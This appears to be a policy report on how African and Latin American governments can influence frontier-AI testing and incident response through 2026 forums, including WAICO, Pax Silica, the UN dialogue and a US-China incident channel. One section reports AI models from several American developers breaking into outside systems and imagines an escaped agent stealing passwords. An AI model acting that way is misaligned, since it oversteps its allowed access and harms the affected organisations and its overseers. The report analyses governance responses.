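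The African Union set a useful precedent for AI in early 2024, when it adopted a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace. Few of its members had published their own views on the subject. African countries have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and the African Union has been a full member of the G20 since 2023. If the African Union agreed early that safety tests should cover widely spoken African languages, for instance, the drafters of a UN text would find that request hard to ignore.

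Spiniello also recognizes that control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated elsewhere, even when participation is formally broad. The African Union has less authority over its members than the Commission has to enforce the AI Act, and it has no single market as large as Europe's to bar developers from.

The African Union also has few resources for this work. Foreign partners pay for a large part of its programs, and some of them will be its counterparts in AI negotiations. The 22 governments that were drafting strategies in 2025 needed many of the same scarce specialists that a continental negotiating team would need. Agreement among members is also difficult, because Kenya, which already tests frontier models, has different priorities from a country where most people are offline. Members have also made different choices about the American and Chinese groupings of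 2026. A common position that satisfies all 55 members may be too general to guide a standard.

Spiniello's claim is therefore most convincing for UN texts and for requests that require little from members, such as language coverage or funds for capacity-building. It is weaker for technical standards, where a few engineers who attend every meeting can matter more than 55 signatures, and weakest for a company's decision to release a model.

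Latin America has no comparable body. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States has 33 members but no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the yearly presidency does much of the work. The Organization of American States is better staffed, but the United States is a member. UN economists and CAF support research and meetings but can't negotiate for governments. The ministerial declarations come closest to a common position. Brazil pursues its aims through the BRICS group of emerging economies as well. The region has a practical advantage over Africa, since evaluations in Spanish and Portuguese would cover most of its people.

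### Where the main instruments stand

The table gives the latest confirmed stage of each instrument.

| Country or body | Instrument | Status | Coverage of models | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Endorsed; not binding | General guidance; no duties for developers | African Union Commission and member states |
| Kenya | AI strategy, 2025; robotics and AI bill, 2023 | Strategy adopted; bill pending in 2025 | No specific rules for frontier or open-weight models | Digital ministry; the bill would create a society |
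| Nigeria | Draft strategy, 2024; four consolidated bills | Bills passed second reading in December 2024 | General duties for developers and users; no separate rules for frontier models | Digital ministry for the strategy |
| Rwanda | National AI policy, 2023 | Approved; not binding | None | ICT ministry |
| South Africa | AI policy framework, 2024 | Published; not binding | None | Communications department |
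| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in 2024; in the Chamber in November 2026 | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including open ones | ANPD with sector regulators, if the bills pass |
| Chile | AI bill, 2024 | Sent to the Senate in 2025 | Mainly uses | Data protection agency, if the bill passes |
| Peru | Law of 2023 and regulation of 2025 | In force, with deadlines by sector | Uses only | Digital government office under the prime minister |
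| El Salvador | AI promotion law, 2025 | In force | Incentives and limited liability for developers; no required evaluations | National AI agency |

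## February to August 2026: the Delhi summit, the UN dialogue and two rival groupings

African and Latin American AI laws rarely reach the foreign companies that build the models, so governments in both regions depend largely on international bodies to influence how those models are tested and released. In 2026 they had more such bodies to choose from. India hosted a summit in February, the Group of Seven (G7) met in France in June, and the UN opened its dialogue in Geneva in July. That summer the United States also enlarged Pax Silica, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

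### The India AI Impact Summit

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organizations, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the EU, endorsed its declaration. The American and British governments had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

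The Delhi declaration committed its signatories to little. It describes secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust, but relies on voluntary, industry-led measures to achieve it. It does not set the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised in Seoul. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States still totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could nonetheless sign the declaration because it gives nobody authority over American companies.

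The declaration is more specific about access. It includes a voluntary charter on spreading basic AI resources and a collection of AI applications that worked in one country and others could copy. The main technical project is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A ministry in Lusaka would get more use from a benchmark it can download than from another statement of principles, though it would still need computing power and staff to run the tests.

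In Delhi, a group of AI companies promised to publish anonymized data on how people use their models and to improve evaluations across languages and cultures. The second promise addresses the weakness that the Network found in its tests in Kiswahili and other languages. But it is voluntary, so each company decides which languages to test and whether to show a health ministry the results.

India also signed the Pax Silica declaration during the summit, which was the most inclusive AI meeting so far. It thereby joined an American grouping, and it has stayed out of the Chinese one.

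### The G7 at Évian

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral to the G7 summit at Évian on June 15–17, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over lunch. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries. This gave Kenya and Brazil rare access to the governments and companies that decide how frontier models reach the market, though they attended as guests rather than members.

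According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted nine declarations. One, on protecting children online, calls for age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed incident sharing and supply chains, but the results had little to do with testing frontier models.

The G7 leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, a technical instrument the group could have built on. The G7 began the process in 2023, and companies can use it to report voluntarily how they manage AI risks. In May 2026, ministers updated the reporting framework, adding more sources of data, and encouraged companies to use the OECD's categories for incidents. Shared categories help a regulator in one country tell whether companies in two others have had the same problem.

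### A scientific panel that makes no recommendations

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has a three-year mandate and presented its first report at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026.

The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. It attributes the AI divide to unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access. It says the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the first two UN dialogues.

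The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence. So the panel can report that models produce unsafe answers more readily in some languages, but it does not tell governments to require tests in those languages before release. This makes it easier for the United States and China to accept the same findings, but a small ministry without specialists has to work out for itself how to respond to them. A planned brief on how well different governance instruments work may help such ministries, because finding that one instrument works better than another is close to recommending it.

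The panel avoided making recommendations, but a Tech Policy Press article cited by Tanner and colleagues argued that its first report had failed to establish the panel's independence.

### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on July 6–7. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The four themes were AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights with human oversight.

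The organizers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they aren't a representative survey. The two aims also overlap more than the ranking suggests. A Kenyan institute that trains people to test models in Kiswahili both builds capacity and improves safety. But when money is short, a government might have to choose between chips for start-ups and salaries for evaluators.

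The three powers that matter most for frontier models took different positions:

- The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, Katie Strickland, who spoke for adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Washington also argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters.
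- The EU, represented by the Commission's Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.
- China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality in AI.

China's position was closest to what governments had ranked first in the consultations, and the EU's was closest to what most other groups had ranked first. The United States also favored adoption, but mainly through private companies. None of the three offered to let other governments help test a model before release.

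Experts and officials disagreed about the meeting when they discussed it on July 23 at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of meetings whose rules keep speakers anonymous. Tanner and colleagues report that several thought the dialogue had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found its discussions abstract. The dialogue's mandate supports the doubters, because so far it provides for only one more session.

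### What else began in Geneva

Several smaller bodies started work around the time of the dialogue. On July 2 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government from Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

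The commission gives these four African leaders direct contact with companies that their regulators would struggle to summon. The leaders could ask those companies to test models in Hausa or Kinyarwanda before releasing them. But the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, and the companies on it also sell chips, cloud services and models.

A UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network opened on July 5. JKUAT, a Kenyan university of agriculture and technology, is a founding member through its AI center (JKUAT, 2026). A network of universities could train the evaluators that testing institutes lack, without waiting for a yearly summit.

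The initiative closest to technical governance came from China. At the ITU's AI for Good summit on July 7–10, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. It calls on organizations worldwide to pool their testing skills and benchmarks. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on.)

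China is outside the Network, so the initiative could give Chinese testers foreign partners and let other governments outside the Network take part in joint testing. But Tanner and colleagues describe a call to cooperate and no completed tests. Much would depend on who chose the benchmarks and who could run the models. If a Brazilian university contributed Portuguese questions and the Chinese academy did everything else, Brazil would have about as much control as Kenya had in the Network's multilingual exercise.

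Chinese open-weight models would be a sensible place to begin, because every participant with enough computing power could run the same files and check the others' results.

### How WAICO began and who joined

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023. The initiative emphasized national sovereignty over AI and treated the technology as a public good to be developed under the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

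Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before the next World AI Conference opened, with the UN Secretary-General in attendance. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the founders by region:

| Region | Founding signatories, July 16 | Joined on July 30–31 |
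|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | 13: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10: Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
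| Europe | 2: Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC repeats a Chinese center's estimate that these 37 members have nearly half the world's land and population. China alone has some 1.4 billion people, so the estimate is a poor measure of the organization's support elsewhere. Xinhua reported that by November 9 the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and the ministry still spoke of getting the organization up and running.

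### What WAICO is supposed to do

WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. A council of members makes the decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The council can admit observers and set up working groups. In August 2026 the organization had not yet settled its leadership.

SESEC describes three priorities. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI applications with suppliers and to support open-source projects. The third is to help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

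WAICO's general aims include safety, but its three priorities include neither model testing nor standard-setting. However, a Chinese foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, had said in 2025 that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A working group could still take up standard-setting. SESEC leaves open whether members will then bring their own approaches or simply adopt Chinese standards.

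Matching countries with suppliers could have a similar effect without any formal standard. If most of the suppliers are Chinese, a ministry that finds a medical chatbot through WAICO will probably also get the tests its Chinese developer considers sufficient.

### A development partner or a display

*Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese state website, presents WAICO as a place where developing countries can finally take part in drafting the rules, in contrast to Western export controls and exclusive groupings. It also cites Beijing's commitments to provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, and AI cooperation centers for the members of regional bodies such as the African Union.

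The training averages 1,000 places a year. WAICO had 36 members other than China as of August, and if only they shared the places, each would get about 28 a year. That would be valuable to a country with five AI safety specialists if the courses taught people to test models. A short seminar on the uses of AI in farming would do much less for technical governance.

Some African organizations share this hopeful view. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* reports that TICON Africa, a confederation of technology groups, sees WAICO as a significant opportunity to strengthen the continent's skills. Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining reflected the country's growing commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Neither statement mentions a specific benefit WAICO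 has promised.

Brazil may have had wider reasons for joining WAICO. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) notes that the two countries have been talking more about cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Membership requires little of Brazil and could help those talks, whatever the organization achieves.

Speakers at the same anonymous forum that discussed the UN dialogue were sceptical of WAICO, calling it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said it had few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. They also argued that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

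The remark about African participation is hard to reconcile with the list of members, since ten of the 29 founders were African and three more countries joined a week after the forum met. The remark about rank is partly right, since ministers signed for Ethiopia and Togo but ambassadors signed for Sudan, Tanzania and Dominica, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. An ambassador's signature is just as valid, though it may suggest that the government considered the decision less important.

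The criticism about commitments is the most convincing. A training program that Beijing could have run alone doesn't show that the organization works. Better evidence would be a budget funded by several members, or a council decision that changed a Chinese proposal. WAICO is too new to have produced either, so both views are still partly predictions.

### Pax Silica grows to 24 signatories

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a narrower project with a non-binding declaration on supply chains. At its second summit, in Washington on June 25–26, 2026, ten partners joined, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen other countries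 took part as affiliates. No African country has signed the declaration.

At the same summit, 35 countries including the United States signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, endorsing a pro-growth approach to AI. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, whose 24 members are counted separately.

On July 1 the State Department invited applications for an expected three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. This initial funding is modest for a grouping that wants to reorganize the supply of high-value hardware. The money comes from an international technology fund under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes chip production, and Tanner and colleagues report that more will probably follow.

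The funding is for a system that checks the origin of goods and the identity of shippers so that trusted cargo moves faster. It will connect to the tracking tools that customs offices, port operators and shipping companies already use. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first. If the pilot works, the system will expand to other Pax Silica economies.

This part of Pax Silica comes closest to technical governance. A reliable record of where a shipment of chips came from and where it went could help customs officers notice chips diverted to a banned buyer. Panama would also gain experience with one kind of verification that AI agreements may need. But the system's stated purpose is speed, and its record ends when the chips leave the port, so it can't show who later uses them or what model they train.

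Several speakers at the July forum asked what Pax Silica offers its members, given that it has no public framework or roadmap. After the US government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models. The request is fair for Chile or Costa Rica, which have aligned their supply policy with Washington and could still lose a model overnight. The declaration doesn't promise them continued service or a role in testing.

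### Pre-release access for the US government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives foreign partners no such role either. Tanner and colleagues explain that officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary access of up to 30 days before release applies to these models. Under the order, the Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

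Only the US government has this access. If an American company planned to launch a model in the United States and Kenya on the same day, American agencies could examine it for a month beforehand, but the Kenyan institute would have to wait for the launch unless the company or the agencies agreed to share something. Because the process is classified, Kenya might not learn that officials had singled out the model.

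Other countries can still benefit. If American officials find that a model makes it easy to attack hospital networks, the developer may fix the model for everyone, and patches from the clearinghouse protect any hospital that installs them. But the order gives the agencies little reason to look for failures that occur when people use a model in languages such as Kiswahili or Quechua.

Separately, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the center works with foreign institutes, it would be the natural channel for sharing results, if the order's access framework involves it at all.

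### Which countries belong to what

The table combines the Network's membership, SESEC's list of WAICO members and the Pax Silica signatories that Tanner and colleagues report, as of August 2026. It omits WAICO's 38th member, which joined later.

| Membership | Africa (54 countries) | Latin America and the Caribbean (33 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| The Network and WAICO | Kenya | None |
| WAICO only | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
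| Pax Silica only | None | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama |
| None of the three | The other 41, including Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda | The other 23, including Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay |

Most African and Latin American countries have joined none of the three, but that doesn't necessarily isolate them. Nigeria and Rwanda, for example, sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, and Mexico and Peru belong to APEC, whose digital ministers were due to meet in China in July. A country that stays out can also buy from both sides without having to justify its purchases to either.

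WAICO has brought in many governments that were not in earlier forums. The UN's advisory body examined seven initiatives in 2024, and 118 countries belonged to none of them. Those countries appear to include ten of WAICO's 13 African members and all of its Latin American and Caribbean members except Brazil. Two countries from the same group, El Salvador and Panama, have joined Pax Silica.

The two groupings divide Latin America more than Africa. Brazil and Argentina, neighbors and South America's two largest economies, are on different sides, which will make it harder to agree on common tests in Spanish and Portuguese. African countries have either joined WAICO or joined neither grouping. Several speakers at the July forum feared that the two groupings would make the debate even more of a contest between the United States and China.

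Kenya is the only country in the table with a place in both a Western-led testing body and the Chinese-led organization. Its institute could apply the Network's published methods to Chinese open-weight models and offer the results to WAICO's members, who could read them without permission from the American or Chinese government. The institute would still have to keep confidential anything other Network members had shared privately.

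## September to December 2026: a US-China incident channel and calls for a global framework

The United States and China spent the summer of 2026 recruiting members for rival groups, but by September they were also negotiating with each other about AI. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington on September 23–25, and the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

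Expectations were low. During the visit, President Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. Afterwards, the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs in a story published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The story also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to keep the relationship stable.

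### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as a fact sheet late on September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight points in the Chinese account.

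*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel. The passages match almost word for word, but the Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese wrote "in November 2026". The Americans also call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), while the Chinese text keeps "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term.

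Trump introduced "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word AI, so to him the two terms mean the same thing. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read the term that way could decide that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a server was not an "SI incident", even though officials in Beijing would expect a call.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That category would be narrower than all serious AI failures, and the published wording doesn't make clear whether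 China accepted it.

### The incidents earlier in 2026

By September, several American models had broken into systems outside the laboratories that were testing them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and Anthropic then made its disclosures about Claude. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their own models. No government had ordered any of these break-ins, but a foreign victim who sees only an attack from American servers can't easily know that. The two governments' short AI passages mention none of the incidents,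 so the idea that the incidents helped prompt the channel is an inference from the timing and from the kind of misunderstanding an alert could prevent.

### What a useful alert would require

Suppose an agent escapes from an American laboratory and starts stealing passwords from a Chinese telecom company. For the channel to help, the developer has to notice and tell Washington. American officials then have to decide the incident is serious enough to report, and they have to pass on details the company can use, such as the addresses the agent is working from. Chinese officials also have to believe the report.

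The alert could fail at any of these points. Governments often depend on the developer for information, as the EU did after the Hugging Face breach. The alert is also hard to believe, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would call it an accident too. Detailed logs would be better evidence, but they could reveal how capable the model is.

EconoTimes cites two experts on these problems. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust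 could prevent even that. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel.

The channel could also miss incidents involving open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack a bank, Moonshot and the Chinese government may not know. The victim's government would probably find out first, and it may not be part of the US-China channel.

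### Who else would hear of an incident

The channel is bilateral, and the two governments' passages on AI do not mention other countries. If an escaped agent attacked a hospital in Mombasa, Kenya would have no right under the agreement to a warning and no way to send one through the channel. Its officials could contact the developer or a friendly embassy, or turn to other members of the Network, which exists to improve testing rather than to handle emergencies. The EU is better placed because its own rules require developers to report serious incidents.

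Other countries could still benefit indirectly. A quick call might get a developer to stop an agent before it reached Mombasa, and might keep two nuclear powers from escalating over a mistake. But a hospital needs to know which addresses to block and which software to patch, and would get that information only if somebody chose to pass it on.

The channel came out of trade talks and a summit between two governments, so African and Latin American countries took no part in the negotiations. Neither power wants the dialogue to become a global framework. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. When asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel,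 according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's answer allows other governments a larger role, but the spokesperson did not offer to share incident alerts with them.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and American officials had held a first AI dialogue that September, during trade consultations in the United States shortly before Xi's visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but officials from the two countries had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

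They left the details for November because time was short, Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account describes three possible subjects:

- a common way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- rules for the channel, such as which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report
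- a broader discussion in which China takes full part and more countries can be heard

The second subject would fill most of the gaps in the September agreement. The third is the only one that could include countries such as Ghana or Peru, but it comes from a media account's list of possibilities, not an agreed agenda. The account also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that the state could try out cooperation first if Washington moved slowly. California could offer experience with incident reports, though it can't speak for the federal government in a crisis.

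In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States and China agreed on such practices between themselves, other governments would face a finished standard, much as they did with the early AI principles.

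It remains unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes reports that neither government had announced a date as of November 17. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption with the article still described the dialogue as due that month.

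Bessent had said the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on November 19 would advance the dialogue, and officials could perhaps count it toward that dialogue. But the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs, so it could not have replaced a session in which specialists decided who should call whom, and about what.

### What the leaders wrote and said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter amid friction over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The new limits could also affect a data center operator in Brazil or Kenya that wanted Chinese customers.

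*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xinhua's written account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation.

Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. His position is consistent with the incident channel, because two governments can warn each other without setting rules for anyone else. It is much harder to reconcile with a UN framework.

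The announcement of "minimum guardrails" has weaker support. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to establish them, but its summary does not attribute the phrase to anyone or list the guardrails. Xinhua's account does not mention them. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, while Reuters reported a day later that the truce's fate would probably depend on their next meeting. The phrase may come from a real remark, but it does not show that the two governments agreed on a safety standard.

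On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second, narrower version, an army could still let a drone choose its own target in a small strike.

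Xi's general remark about human control fits either version, but Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major operations would go much further but would be harder to check, because an outsider can't tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the attack.

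| Point | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments' written accounts, September | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written accounts, September | Whether the November exchange took place |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, November 10 | Whether China agreed to discuss it |
| Coordination on AI security risks | Xinhua's written account of Xi's remarks, November 19 | Any specific measure |
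| Opposition to global regulation | Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, November 19 | Whether he would accept any common rules |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A news aggregator's report, November 19 | Who used the phrase, and what it covers |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC, November 20 | Which decisions, and how to check |

The Shenzhen summit gave African and Latin American governments little they could use. Chile, Mexico and Peru belong to APEC, but Trump and Xi discussed AI coordination in a bilateral meeting. As Bessent described it, the military understanding covers only the United States and China, so an African army that bought a drone from either country could still let it attack without human approval. The next chance to raise these subjects is the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the African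 Union are G20 members.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, ten days before Shenzhen, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

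The Call's promises are weak because it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model, or send an alert weeks after an incident. The EU's code of practice does set deadlines for incident reports.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, so it does not commit the two countries that host most frontier developers. The absence of Google and Meta also matters because models from all four American developers mentioned above broke into outside systems in 2026, and only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Moonshot and other Chinese developers of open-weight models would be even harder to reach through a Western-led pledge.

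The Call nevertheless has an advantage over the US-China channel, because developers themselves signed it. They usually know about an incident before any government does, and they can fix the model. But only six countries signed, so nearly all of the 87 countries in Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean are outside it. A promise to share alerts helps Ghana or Colombia only if the signatories also publish the alerts or send them to governments that did not sign. A health ministry in either country could ask for this as a condition of its next contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

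### The Secretary-General's call for a framework within a year

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had rejected global regulation.

The proposal would give African and Latin American governments far more influence than the channel or the Paris Call. The two regions have 87 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, ten short of a majority if every country votes. In a negotiation, they could ask for a duty to warn any country affected by an incident, and for a contact point where governments without a frontier developer could report incidents. The US and China can decide without them whether to add either to their channel.

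A vote alone would not make the framework work. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and independent overseers would need access to models and records that American and Chinese companies hold. China's preference for the UN as the main channel may help negotiations, but Beijing might still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese laboratory. The United States has rejected global governance of AI altogether. A framework without the two countries could still set up a shared incident register or a common reporting form, which other governments could use when an American or Chinese model failed on their territory.

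The timetable is also tight. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to lead almost all the work. The UN dialogue's second session, in May 2027, will come about six months before the deadline. Governments that want to influence the text would need to agree on their requests well before that session.

Several had expressed a general preference for the UN before the incident channel, the Paris Call and Guterres's appeal. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, declared in Rio de Janeiro that the UN should be at the core of AI governance. Governments prioritised capacity-building before the Geneva dialogue, so many may want money and training in return for supporting a framework on risks. A country without specialists would need both to act on an alert, because somebody has to read it, find the affected systems and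 shut them off.

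## Why coordination still comes late and seldom

Funding and new rules could each remove some of the obstacles to earlier and more frequent coordination. The obstacles that are hardest to remove depend on what governments, especially those in Washington and Beijing, think they would gain from coordinating.

### The pace of models and the pace of meetings

The second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York on May 3–4, 2027, ten months after the first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 ten days after the first session opened and published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. Any concern a government raises about K3 in New York will therefore be about an outdated model.

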